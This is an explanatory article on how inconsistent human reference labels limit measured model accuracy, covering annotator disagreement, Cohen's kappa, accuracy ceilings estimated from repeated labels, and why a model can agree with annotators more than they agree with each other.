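# Noisy human labels: how they limit measured accuracy, and what tolerance bands change

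## What is measured when a model is scored against human labels?

Researchers often measure how well a machine-learning model performs a task by giving it items that people have already labelled and counting how often its answers match theirs. The items may be online comments marked as toxic or acceptable, chest X-rays with the abnormalities outlined, student essays with grades, or pairs of sentences labelled by whether one follows from the other. The collection of labelled items is called a test set, and a person who assigns the labels is an annotator. The label used to score the model's answer is the reference label. Many papers call it the "ground truth", although it records what one or more people decided.

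The simplest score is exact-match accuracy, the share of items on which the model's answer equals the reference label:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{items on which the answer equals the reference label}}{\text{all items}}$$

A model that matches the reference label on 870 of 1,000 items scores 87%. Each of the 130 mismatches lowers the score by the same amount, whether the model was wrong, the label was wrong, or the item had two defensible answers. On an ordered scale, such as essay grades from 1 to 6, answering 4 when the label is 5 lowers the score as much as answering 1. A tolerance band can change this by accepting any answer within a set margin of the label.

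### Where reference labels come from

The cheapest method is to have one annotator label each item, with no check on the label. More careful teams have a panel of annotators label each item independently, then combine their answers into a panel label, by majority vote for categories or by averaging for ratings. Some teams instead have an adjudicator, usually an expert, decide the items on which the annotators differ. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009), in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, list two more practices from computational linguistics, in which the annotators discuss disputed items until they agree or the team removes those items from the test set. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman favour testing only on agreed items, because nobody can yet say what the correct label of a disputed item is. The resulting test set contains mostly easy items, so a high score on it is weak evidence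 of how well the model handles hard ones.

Published test sets often come without a clear account of how several annotators' labels were combined into one. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) surveyed 591 publications that introduced text datasets. Among those with several labels to reconcile, 34% reported majority voting, 14% reported curation by hand, and 46% did not make the method clear. Only two used a statistical method that gives more weight to the more reliable annotators. To save money, some teams collect a single label for most items and several labels for a subset, which they use to measure how far annotators agree. Of the 288 agreement figures in the survey, 91 came from such a subset, with a median size of 200 items. The sample leans towards popular datasets from leading conferences, so Klie and colleagues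 expect that practice in the field as a whole is worse than their figures suggest.

### Why labels vary

Two people may label the same item differently for several reasons. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) distinguishes five problems, drawing on 132 publications and interviews with ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams. Annotators may fail to follow the instructions because they are tired or scan for keywords instead of reading. The instructions may be too vague to settle the case. The item may contain too little information for anyone to label it. The answer may depend on the annotator's values or beliefs. Finally, the annotator may be the wrong kind of person for the task, or may not be a person, as when an AI system supplies labels meant to record human preferences.

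Each source needs a different remedy. Retraining helps an annotator who ignored the instructions, but it doesn't fix unclear instructions. Harvey and colleagues cite a study in which annotation managers treated low agreement as carelessness and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, although disagreement on that scale more likely came from vague instructions or unanswerable items.

Annotators can disagree in more ways when a task gives them more freedom. According to *Label Convergence* (Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst, 2024), annotators who outline objects in images may draw the edge in different places, give the same object different names, miss an object, mark one that is not there, or disagree on whether two overlapping things are one object or two.

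Statisticians have a compact way of writing this down. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow the measurement-error model that survey researchers and psychologists use and adapt it to labelling. On an underlying scale, the response of annotator *i* to item *j* on occasion *t* is

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

Here μ is the true value for the item, and the other terms are departures from it. β is the difficulty of the item. For example, any reader may have trouble with "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", because the grammar leaves unclear whether the bird or the cage can talk. ρ is a stable tendency of the annotator. Someone without medical knowledge may label a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures false every time. σ is a momentary slip, as when a tired annotator marks "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth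 is" false despite knowing it is true.

Momentary slips are random error. They differ from one labelling to the next, so a panel can average them out. If each annotator independently gets 20% of yes-or-no items wrong, a majority of three is wrong on 10.4% of items and a majority of five on 5.8%, and the error rate keeps falling as the panel grows. Adding annotators does not remove systematic error, because annotators share it or repeat it. If the instructions lead everyone to misread a certain type of comment, a panel of fifty will misread it just as a panel of three would, although the larger panel's label will seem more reliable.

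An individual's stable tendency falls somewhere between these cases. The reference labels fully reflect it when that person labels the test set alone, while a panel dilutes it to the extent that the other members do not share it. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) gives a clear example. In the third round of labelling, a new annotator joined two who had worked on the earlier rounds. The newcomer found stigma in 66.7% of the items and the other two in 30.0% and 24.7%, and exact agreement dropped to 39%. Had the newcomer labelled the test set alone, a model that found stigma in 30% of items could have matched at most about 63% of the labels. These percentages are not enough to tell whether the newcomer was oversensitive or the other two had grown used to missing stigma.

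Random and systematic label errors can also push a measured score in opposite directions. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, reporting earlier simulations by Reidsma and Carletta, explain that random flips in the labels often make a model look worse than it is, because the model does not reproduce them. But when an annotator overuses a label, a model that also overuses it gets credit for matching the annotator's errors, and its score comes out too high.

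So far, "error" has implied that each item has one right answer, which is doubtful for many tasks. Plank (2022), in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, proposed the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between annotators, because "disagreement" suggests that their views cannot all be right. In the notation of Chew and colleagues, each annotator then has their own truth, $\mu_{ij} = \mu_j + \delta_{ij}$, where $\delta_{ij}$ is a stable difference in how that person interprets the item. Two people with different thresholds for what is offensive can label "You're being ridiculous" differently every time without either making a mistake.

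Counting votes is not enough to tell a wrong label from a legitimate difference. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked four annotators to label 500 pairs of sentences according to whether the first makes the second true, makes it false or leaves it open, and to write a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, the same four judged all the explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if every annotator who had given it rejected all their own explanations for it.

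In one sentence pair from Weber-Genzel and colleagues, the first sentence puts the price of newspaper preprints as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the second puts it as high as $5. Initially one annotator chose "true", one chose "false" and two left the question open. On review, the first two withdrew their labels, but two of their colleagues still found the explanation for "false" acceptable. Across the whole set, 37.6% of items had at least one label that its own annotator rejected on review. Removing those labels lowered the average number of different labels per item from about 1.76 to 1.5, so some disagreement remained. Weber-Genzel and colleagues drew their items from a pool on which earlier annotators had already disagreed, so these figures are not typical of sentence pairs in general. Still, the set contained both labeling errors and real disagreement, often in the same item.

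Annotators also disagree about which of two chatbot answers is better. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two preference datasets in which annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. Yet major public preference datasets record one annotator's choice or a single consensus label.

### Human agreement, self-agreement and Cohen's kappa

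Since the truth is usually out of reach, teams check their labels by comparing annotators with one another. Human agreement is how often two annotators give the same item the same label. As a plain percentage it can mislead badly when one label is much more common than the other. Take two annotators who sort the same 100 comments into acceptable and toxic:

| | B: acceptable | B: toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
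| **A: acceptable** | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| **A: toxic** | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| **Total** | 94 | 6 | 100 |

The two annotators agree on 92 comments, but 90 of those are comments that neither labeled toxic. They agree on only two of the ten comments that at least one of them labeled toxic.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that two annotators would reach by chance if each kept to their own proportions of labels but ignored the comments:

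$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is 0.92. By chance both would choose "acceptable" with probability 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.8836 and "toxic" with probability 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.0036, so $p_e$ is 0.8872. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872), or about 0.29, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If the two labels had been equally common and the annotators had still agreed on 92 comments, $p_e$ would have been 0.5 and kappa 0.84.

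*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, describes the "kappa paradox", in which skewed labels give a low kappa despite high observed agreement. Some researchers see the low value as a fair warning, and others as an artefact of how kappa defines chance. AC1, an alternative by the statistician Kilem Gwet, uses a much lower estimate of chance agreement when labels are skewed, and comes to 0.91 for the table above. A chance-corrected agreement figure therefore means little without the name of the measure and the proportions of the labels. The usual verbal grades ("fair" for a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40, "almost perfect" above 0.80) add little, and Klie and colleagues call such boundaries arbitrary.

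Even when kappa is respectable, many of the agreed labels can also be due to chance. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman consider two annotators who agree on 900 of 1,000 items, with two equally common labels and a kappa of 0.8. If annotators in effect toss a coin on hard items, the 100 disagreements imply roughly another 100 items on which they agreed by chance. About one in nine of the agreed labels would then be due to chance.

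Self-agreement is how often an annotator gives the same item the same label on two occasions. Teams rarely measure it. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported it. The study also had 16 people label 200 short texts twice, two weeks apart. On average, people repeated their own label 74.2% of the time and matched another person's 66.7% of the time. Both numbers are probably low because the researchers chose texts on which earlier annotators had disagreed. But *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of irritating rhetorical habits in research papers, found comparable self-agreement when it included repeated items. One annotator kept 61 of 80 labels and the other kept 67.

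Comparing annotators' consistency with themselves to their agreement with each other may help explain why labels vary. If people are consistent with themselves but disagree with each other, they probably hold different views or apply different standards. If they do neither consistently, the item is probably unclear or the work is poor. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of pairs of texts on a five-point scale. Every repeated rating fell within one point of the original, while agreement between annotators on overall similarity was only 0.373 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure that also suits ordered scales. That looks like the first pattern, although staying within one point is a much easier test than repeating a rating exactly. The method is unproven for diagnosing single items. When Abercrombie and colleagues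 asked two experts to sort their texts into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, the categories did not match the agreement figures, and the experts agreed little with each other, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47.

### Match with the labels or match with the truth

Neither kind of agreement shows that the labels are correct. Annotators can agree because they share a misconception, so Harvey and colleagues warn against treating agreement as evidence of validity. A quick check by a dataset's makers can also miss many wrong labels. TACRED's creators inspected 300 items from their dataset, which covers relations between people and organisations in text, and estimated that 6.7% were wrong. Klie and colleagues report that a later team checked the whole dataset and put the figure at 23.9%.

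An accuracy of 87% can therefore estimate either of two quantities. The first is how often the model gives the label that these annotators, under these instructions, would give. This is a sensible measure when the aim is to predict human judgements, and it doesn't assume that there is a single right answer. The second is how often the model is right, which assumes that a right answer exists and that the labels are close to it. Even when the truth about an item is unknown or contested, some labels can be worse than others. As Harvey and colleagues point out, someone who doesn't know a tree's species can still see that "strawberry" is the wrong label for a photo of it.

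The two quantities can even rank models in opposite orders. For example, if a test has 100 items, each with one correct answer, and eight of the reference labels are wrong, a model that is always right scores 92%. A model that has learned to reproduce the annotators' mistakes as well as their correct answers scores 100%, but is right only 92% of the time. Which quantity the score is supposed to estimate determines whether inconsistent labels put a ceiling on a model's score, whether a model can be better than the people who labelled its test, and what a correction for noisy labels should correct.

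## How high can a model score when the labels are inconsistent?

If the aim is to match the labels that a particular group of people would assign, the highest possible score depends on how widely their labels spread. Imagine asking every annotator in the group about item *i*, and let $p_i(y)$ be the share who choose label *y*. When the reference label comes from one annotator picked at random, a model that answers *y* matches it with probability $p_i(y)$. The best answer is therefore the most common label, and the chance of a match is the share of annotators who choose it. The average of that share over all *M* items is the ceiling:

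$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\max_y\, p_i(y)$$

The formula does not require a true answer, but it assumes that the model's only input is the item. A model that was also given the labeller's identity could learn that person's habits and score higher. Statisticians call the gap between the ceiling and 100% the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier can reach.

### One label or a majority of three

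Consider a test set with two possible labels. On 60% of the items, 95% of annotators choose the more common label. On another 30% of items 75% of them do, and on the last 10% only 55% do. With one label per item, the ceiling is

$$0.60\times 0.95 + 0.30\times 0.75 + 0.10\times 0.55 = 0.570 + 0.225 + 0.055 = 0.85$$

If annotators choose the more common label 85% of the time, a model that always predicts that label scores 85% on average, and no model can expect to score higher. On a test of 1,000 such items, the best model's score typically varies by about one percentage point, depending on which annotator happened to label each item. A score of 90% would therefore be suspicious, though 86% would not be surprising.

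Now suppose that three annotators label each item independently and their majority vote becomes the reference label. If a share *q* of annotators favours the more common label, the majority lands on it when all three choose it or exactly two do, which happens with probability $q^3 + 3q^2(1-q)$. For the three kinds of item this comes to 0.9928, 0.8438 and 0.5748, so the ceiling is

$$0.60\times 0.9928 + 0.30\times 0.8438 + 0.10\times 0.5748 \approx 0.906$$

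| Share of items | Match with one label | Match with a majority of three | Match with a majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 95.0% | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| 30% | 75.0% | 84.4% | 89.6% |
| 10% | 55.0% | 57.5% | 59.3% |
| **All items (ceiling)** | **85.0%** | **90.6%** | **92.8%** |

The items are as ambiguous as before, but a panel's majority is easier to predict than one person's choice. Most of the gain comes from the moderately contested items. On the 55% items, adding annotators helps slowly, and even with 101 of them the majority would pick the less popular label about 16% of the time. The calculation covers only random error, so if a panel's members share a misreading, the ceiling is still near 100%.

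A ceiling is therefore only meaningful for a given scoring rule. If each label came from one person, a model that scores 88% on these items is above the ceiling, which is a reason to look for a fault in the test. If each label is the majority vote of three people, the model can still improve. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) makes the same point about scoring rules and adds that a ceiling applies only to one group of annotators, one set of instructions, one context and one list of labels. Human agreement is a different quantity from the ceiling, and it is lower on these items.

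### When each item has a true answer

If the aim is to be right, the calculation needs a true answer for each item and a rate at which the labels miss it. Let θ be the model's true accuracy and ε the share of reference labels that are wrong, and suppose there are only two possible labels. The model's answer matches the reference label in two cases. Either both are right, which happens with probability θ(1−ε), or both are wrong, which happens with probability (1−θ)ε, because with two labels two wrong answers must be the same answer. So

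$$\text{observed accuracy} = \theta(1-\varepsilon) + (1-\theta)\varepsilon$$

A perfect model scores 1−ε, the ceiling in this setting, where ε is the label error rate. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, simulated a classifier that is right on 80% of cases and reference labels that are right on 90%. Its measured accuracy works out to 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.74, six points below its true accuracy because of the label errors. Label errors also shrink the differences between models. With the same labels, true accuracies of 90% and 95% would be measured as 82% and 86%, reducing a five-point lead to four.

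The formula rests on several assumptions that real test sets often break. One is that each item has one true label. Chew and colleagues developed a test of whether a set of labels is more consistent with annotators aiming at a shared truth or with each having a stable truth of their own. Another assumption is that there are only two possible labels. With *K* > 2 labels, a wrong answer often doesn't match a wrong label. If errors spread evenly over the wrong labels, the second term shrinks to (1−θ)ε/(K−1), and Foody's classifier would score about 72% with ten labels.

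The labels must also be equally reliable whether the model is right or wrong. This is doubtful when a person reads the model's answer and marks it correct or incorrect, since a fluent wrong answer can get past a checker. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, therefore use two rates. If a checker accepts a share $s$ of correct answers and a share $\alpha$ of wrong ones, then

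$$\text{observed accuracy} = s\,\theta + \alpha(1-\theta)$$

This reduces to the simpler formula when $s = 1-\varepsilon$ and $\alpha = \varepsilon$. A lenient checker can push the score above the model's true accuracy. For example, a checker who accepts 98% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones would give a model that is 60% accurate a score of 70.8%.

Finally, the formula assumes that the model's errors are unrelated to the label errors. Difficulty alone is enough to break this assumption, because items that are hard for people are often hard for models. Suppose 80% of items are easy and 20% are hard. On the easy items, 5% of labels are wrong and the model is right 95% of the time. On the hard items, 30% of labels are wrong and the model is right 60% of the time. Overall, 10% of labels are wrong and the model is right on 88% of items, so the formula predicts a score of 80.4%. Calculating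 the score for each group separately and combining the results gives 83.2%. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) contains a general result that links true and observed accuracy through the covariance between the model's accuracy and the label-error rate across items.

### When the model shares the annotators' errors

Foody repeated the simulation with every label error falling on a case that the classifier also got wrong. The classifier's true accuracy was still 80% and the labels were 90% correct, but the measured accuracy rose to 90%. Of 1,000 cases, the classifier got 200 wrong, but 100 of those were scored as correct because the reference label had the same error.

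A useless classifier can score well if it shares errors with the labels. In Foody's example, a classifier with the skill of a coin toss shared errors with reference labels that were 70% correct. It matched 80% of the labels, and its Matthews correlation coefficient reached 0.65, where a coin toss should score 0 and a perfect classifier 1.

Observed accuracy depends on how often the classifier and the labels are wrong on the same cases, which can't be determined from the score alone. If the classifier is right on 80% of cases and the labels are right on 90%, observed accuracy can range from 70%, if the two never err on the same case, to 90%, if the classifier repeats every label error. It is 74% if the errors are unrelated. *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels* (Lam and Stork, 2003) derives upper and lower bounds on a classifier's true error rate when the classifier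 and labeller are not independent.

Independence is least plausible when the same annotators, working under the same instructions, produce both the training and test labels, because a good model learns their habits along with the task. This can change which model scores highest. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) tested image classifiers on versions of the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets with progressively more correctly labelled images removed, which raised the share of mislabelled ones. When label errors are common, the model with the highest accuracy on the original labels is less likely to be the best on corrected labels.

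### Estimating the ceiling from repeated labels

One label per item is not enough to determine the highest score a model can reach on a test set. Choi and colleagues similarly point out that one noisy label per answer generally does not determine a model's accuracy when the human checkers' reliability is unknown. The usual remedy is to have several people label each item and estimate $p_i(y)$ as the share who chose label $y$.

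In *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) estimated the lowest achievable error on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They used a version of the test set in which about 50 people had labelled each image, and grouped the categories into two classes in four different ways. For each grouping, they averaged the minority share of the labels across all the images. A neural network called the Vision Transformer had an error rate below the estimated minimum in all four groupings.

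This happened because the two sets of labels were made differently. The makers of CIFAR-10 found images by searching for category names, shrank them, and asked people to filter out the mistakes. The 50 annotators had to name the category from the shrunken image alone, which is harder, so their labels varied more. When Ishida and colleagues scored the network against labels drawn from those 50 people, its error was about equal to the minimum or slightly above it. An accuracy ceiling applies only when the reference labels come from the same process as the labels used to estimate it.

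Researchers collected new human labels for Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and scored a network against them. They estimated the lowest possible error at 3.48%, and the network's error was 3.85%, so a better model could gain only about 0.4 percentage points.

Too few labels per item make the ceiling look too high. Three votes on a two-label item can split only 3–0 or 2–1, so the top label always gets at least two thirds of the votes. If annotators as a whole split 55 to 45 on an item, the top label will get 75% of three votes on average. In the worked example above, three labels per item give an estimated ceiling of 89% on average, when the real ceiling is 85%.

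In *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) proved that for two classes the average error is always in this direction. It shrinks quickly as labels are added to items with a clear majority and slowly for items near an even split. For the two-class CIFAR-10 data, with about 50 labels per image, they showed that the average error is at most 0.28 percentage points. The earlier bound was 56 percentage points.

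Some teams estimate the ceiling from confidence ratings, given by annotators or a language model, instead of from votes. Ushio and colleagues show that this estimate can be wrong even when the ratings are perfectly calibrated, meaning that among items rated 70% likely to be positive, 70% are. Suppose half the items in a test set are positive and every item is clear-cut. Rating every item 50% likely to be positive is perfectly calibrated, but it gives an estimated ceiling of 50% when the true ceiling is 100%.

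### Why the same labels cannot set the ceiling and the test

Using the same repeated labels both to estimate the ceiling and to score the model is circular. In the worked example, suppose a predictor repeats the majority of each item's three labels. It scores 89% against a label drawn from the same three, which seems to confirm the inflated ceiling. Against a new annotator, it scores about 82%, below the real ceiling of 85%, because the majority of three is sometimes the minority view in the whole group.

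*Explainable Agreement through Simulation for Tasks with Subjective Labels* (Foley, 2018) is an early attempt to find the best score that a dataset can support. It uses 343 web pages that annotators had rated for controversy. Foley simulated a human by drawing one of each page's labels at random and scored the draws by AUC, the probability that a controversial page ranks above an uncontroversial one. The median AUC was 0.890 when the draws were scored against the average of each page's labels and 0.852 when they were scored against another random draw. The best published system had reached 0.856, and Foley concluded that no higher result on this dataset would be believable without more labels.

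The simulation supports a somewhat weaker conclusion. The drawn label is one of the labels in the average, which inflates the simulated human's score. A model that learned the typical judgement for each page could also do better than a single simulated annotator.

Splitting the annotators into two groups removes the circularity, because one group's labels are used to set the ceiling and the other's to score the model. But each group is smaller, so the estimates are noisier and the bias from having few labels gets worse.

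### Emotion labels and Fano's bound

Inoshita applied this approach to GoEmotions, a dataset of 57,828 online comments labelled with 27 emotions or "neutral", with an average of only 3.41 annotators per comment. For each comment, Inoshita used the labels from half of the annotators, rounded up, to estimate the ceiling and the remaining labels to score the classifiers.

The study reports the exact ceiling along with a looser limit from information theory, Fano's inequality. It starts from the entropy of an item's labels,

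$$H = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

which measures in bits how unpredictable a label is. It is 0 when all annotators agree and 1 when they split evenly between two labels. Now suppose a model has guessed the label and is wrong with probability *e*. To find out what the label really was, someone would first need to learn whether the guess was right, which takes on average at most $h(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$ bits. If the guess was wrong, they would need to learn which of the other *K*−1 labels was correct, which takes at most $\log_2(K-1)$ bits. Together these must cover the whole uncertainty:

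$$H \le h(e) + e\log_2(K-1)$$

If *H* is large, no model can have a small *e*. For example, when annotators split 75 to 25 between two labels, *H* is 0.81 bits. If those are the only two labels, the smallest error that satisfies the inequality is 25%, which matches the exact figure. With seven labels, the inequality guarantees only that the error is at least about 11.5%, because it uses the entropy but not the fact that five labels got no votes. Inoshita therefore relies mainly on the exact formula and uses Fano's inequality as a second way to calculate the limit. A disagreement between the two can reveal a bad estimate. Applying the inequality to each comment before averaging gives a tighter limit than applying it once to the average entropy.

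Inoshita's estimate of the minimum error depended heavily on the correction for the small number of annotators. With the emotions grouped into seven classes, the raw vote shares gave a minimum error of 25.8%, or a maximum accuracy of 74.2%. NSB, a correction for small samples, gave a minimum error of 39.1%, or a maximum accuracy of 60.9%. The main classifier's error was 38.8%, so it could improve by 13 points under the first estimate and not at all under the second.

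Inoshita expresses this as the share of the classifier's error that no model could remove. The share ranged from 0.38 to 1.03 across the methods, which also included an attempt to separate careless labels from real ambiguity. A share above 1 would mean that the classifier had beaten the ceiling, which Inoshita treats as a sign of a faulty estimate rather than superhuman skill. The only claim that held under every method was that at least about 33% of the error is irreducible. The share also varied with the method in data on offensive language and irony.

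Simulations with a known minimum error of 26.1% support reporting a range. With three annotators per item, the estimate from raw label shares was 7.2 points too low on average and the NSB estimate was 6.4 points too high, but the true value lay between the two estimates in all 100 simulated datasets. An intermediate method that borrows information across items was almost unbiased, although the simulated data came from the family of distributions it assumes.

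The 33% is a cautious minimum. In a check with annotator numbers like those in GoEmotions, the step that removes careless labels estimated carelessness at 37.5% when the true rate was 21.2%, which lowered the estimated minimum error. The upper end of the range is weaker evidence of what stronger models could do, because four of the five classifiers were conventional ones trained on the task, and the only large language model, GPT-4o-mini, did worst, with an error of 52.6%.

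### When the labels are not the limit

A ceiling can also show that noisy labels are a minor problem. In *TamilEOT*, Santhoshkumar (2026) built a detector that uses audio to predict whether a speaker who pauses in a Tamil telephone call has finished. The test set had 4,168 clips from 30 calls. The best model matched 86.13% of the labels, while always answering "finished" matched 63.08%.

The first set of labels came from rules. For instance, a pause within one segment of the transcript was labeled as unfinished speech. Santhoshkumar then listened to 197 clips without seeing their labels. The labels matched Santhoshkumar's judgments on only 70.1% of the clips, and on 44.4% of those labeled unfinished. The errors were systematic because the rules relied on where a transcriber had divided the text, and speakers often finish one sentence and start another within a segment. A model that judged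 every clip as Santhoshkumar did would have scored about 70% against these labels on this sample.

Santhoshkumar replaced the rules with an AI model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, which labelled the clips from the audio and agreed with the listener on 97.5% of the 197. To estimate the accuracy of the test labels, the study divided the clips by whether two clues about the end of a turn pointed the same way: what the other speaker did, and how the transcriber had segmented the speech. Where the clues agreed, which was the case for 62.3% of the test set, the labels were 99.3% accurate. Where they conflicted, the figure was 93.5%. The weighted average is

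$$0.623\times 99.3\% + 0.377\times 93.5\% \approx 97.1\%$$

The best model scores 13.9 points below 100%. If 2.9% of the labels are wrong, they account for at most 2.9 of those points, so at least 11 points are the model's own mistakes.

The 97.1% rests on one listener and a small sample. Five disagreements in 197 clips are statistically compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%. The listener also made mistakes, and changed three judgements on a second hearing after all seven AI models being compared had contradicted them. Restoring the original three judgements would lower the agreement to about 96%. Even so, the ceiling stays well above 86%, so for this detector a better model would raise the score far more than cleaner labels would.

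## Can a model agree with people more than they agree with each other?

It can, although many researchers have written and taught the opposite. They usually reason that if two people give the same label to only 78% of items, no model can match a person on more than 78%. By that logic, a model that reached 78% could not improve further on that test set.

### How human agreement came to be treated as the limit

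An early version of the idea comes from work on word senses. In *Estimating Upper and Lower Bounds on the Performance of Word-Sense Disambiguation Programs*, Gale, Church and Yarowsky (1992) asked what scores to expect from programs that work out which meaning of a word a text uses, for example whether "sentence" means a judge's ruling or a string of words. Their lower bound was the score of a program that ignores the context and always picks a word's most common meaning, about 75% on ambiguous words. For the upper bound, they looked at how often people agree, because they assumed that researchers can measure a program only as well as people can judge its answers.

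How much people agreed depended heavily on the task. In a Princeton dissertation, Julia Jorgensen had nine people sort sentences containing common nouns into groups by meaning, and they agreed 68% of the time. This is below the lower bound, so such labels could hardly show that a program did better than one that ignored the context. Gale and colleagues therefore set an easier task, in which five judges decided whether two lines of text used a word in the same sense. They reported 96.8% agreement, which is how often a judge sided with the majority of the five. By the published counts, any two judges agreed on about 94% of the pairs of lines.

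The concern about measurement is sound, because a test with unreliable labels can't separate a good program from a slightly better one. But Gale and colleagues also called their figure an upper bound on performance, and later writers kept that reading. One paragraph of *Evaluation of NLP Systems*, a handbook chapter by Resnik and Lin (2010), starts with a limit on the ability to measure programs and ends with a limit on the programs themselves. In between, Resnik and Lin use the example of WordNet, a dictionary database with very fine distinctions of meaning. They ask whether any program could match human labels 95% of the time if the labellers agree with each other on WordNet's senses only 75% of the time.

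Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, looked for evidence that human agreement limits how well a system can score. They searched the literature and had a professional search service do the same. Both searches found papers that stated the limit outright, but none of those papers cited a source for it. They also found six papers describing 20 systems that had scored above human agreement, on tasks such as finding medical terms in clinical notes and detecting lies in recordings of trials. For these systems, median human agreement was 0.75 and the median system score was 0.84.

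Some of the counterexamples are weaker than they look because they compare scores on different measures. Nearly all the system scores are F1, which combines the share of a system's positive answers that are correct with the share of the real positives it finds. Researchers often measure human agreement with the chance-corrected kappa instead. Boguslav and Cohen point out that the two measures coincide when annotators mark phrases in running text, because chance agreement is then close to zero. On a yes-or-no task they can be far apart. The two annotators in the earlier example of toxic comments agreed on 92% of items, but their kappa was 0.29, and almost any system would score higher than that.

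Boguslav and Cohen also argue that the 20 results are not noise, because human agreement and system score rise together across them, with a correlation of 0.81. But selecting only results in which the system scored higher than human agreement would produce much of that correlation by itself. Drawing pairs of unrelated numbers between 0 and 1 and keeping only those in which the second is larger gives a correlation of about 0.5. Across all the systems in the study, including those that fell short of human agreement, the correlation was 0.51.

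The belief that models can't exceed human agreement has persisted despite all this. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) lists more than a dozen later papers and several university lectures that repeat it, and a 2024 lecture by Ivan Titov at the University of Edinburgh still calls the agreement rate a "human ceiling". The belief can also lead researchers to pay for new data they may not need. In 2015, Hill, Reichart and Korhonen collected a new set of word-similarity ratings, SimLex-999, partly because systems had reached human agreement on the older sets. Richie and colleagues point out that those sets may still have had room for improvement.

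### Why the best model does better than a second annotator

The claim fails for a simple mathematical reason. Suppose a share $p(y)$ of annotators gives an item the label *y*. Two annotators picked at random both choose *y* with probability $p(y)^2$, so they agree with probability $\sum_y p(y)^2$. A model that always gives the most common label matches a random annotator with probability $\max_y p(y)$, which is never smaller:

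$$\sum_y p(y)^2 \;\le\; \max_y p(y)\,\sum_y p(y) \;=\; \max_y p(y)$$

The second annotator sometimes gives the unusual answer, and the model never does. The two sides are equal only if the annotators are unanimous or split evenly among the labels they use. In the example from the previous section, where the ceiling was 85%, human agreement is 78%:

| Share of items | Two annotators agree | Best model matches one annotator |
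|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90.5% | 95.0% |
| 30% | 62.5% | 75.0% |
| 10% | 50.5% | 55.0% |
| **All items** | **78.1%** | **85.0%** |

Moderately contested items contribute most of the gap. With two possible labels, the gap on a single item is largest, at 12.5 percentage points, when annotators split 75 to 25.

The same argument applies to one person who labels the items twice. If their answers vary from day to day, a model that always gives their usual answer will match them more often than they match themselves, so self-agreement is not an upper limit on the model's accuracy either.

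Human agreement still limits the score, but less tightly. Because $(\max p)^2$ is one of the terms in $\sum p^2$, the largest share can't exceed the square root of the agreement on that item, and the same holds for the averages over a test set. So when each reference label comes from one random annotator, the ceiling lies between human agreement and its square root. In the example these are 78.1% and 88.4%. For WordNet senses, 75% agreement allows a score of at most about 87%. Resnik and Lin were right that 95% was out of reach on such labels, but a program could have scored well above 75%.

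When labels are the majority vote of three annotators, the model's 90.6% ceiling should be compared with about 82%, the rate at which a fourth annotator would match that vote. Comparing it with the 78% agreement between two people would flatter the model, because people also match a majority vote more often than they match each other.

### What simulated annotators show

Richie and colleagues tested this by simulation. Each item was a number *x* drawn from a normal distribution, and an annotator labelled it positive with probability $1/(1+e^{-x})$, so labels were fairly predictable for items far from zero and close to a coin toss for items near zero. Two annotators each labelled half of 1,000 training items, and both labelled the same 100 test items. The researchers trained a logistic regression model on the training labels, scored it against each annotator, and averaged the results.

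Over 100 runs, the model had an average F1 of 0.67 against the annotators, compared with 0.58 for the annotators against each other. The corresponding kappas were about 0.35 and 0.16. The formulas above give similar results for this set-up, with match rates of about 67% for the best model and 59% for two annotators.

The set-up was deliberately simple, so Richie and colleagues then varied four things: how far the annotators' standards differed, how consistent the annotators were, whether they used information that the model lacked, and whether the model always gave its best guess or sometimes answered at random. The model did better than human agreement in 46 of the 54 combinations.

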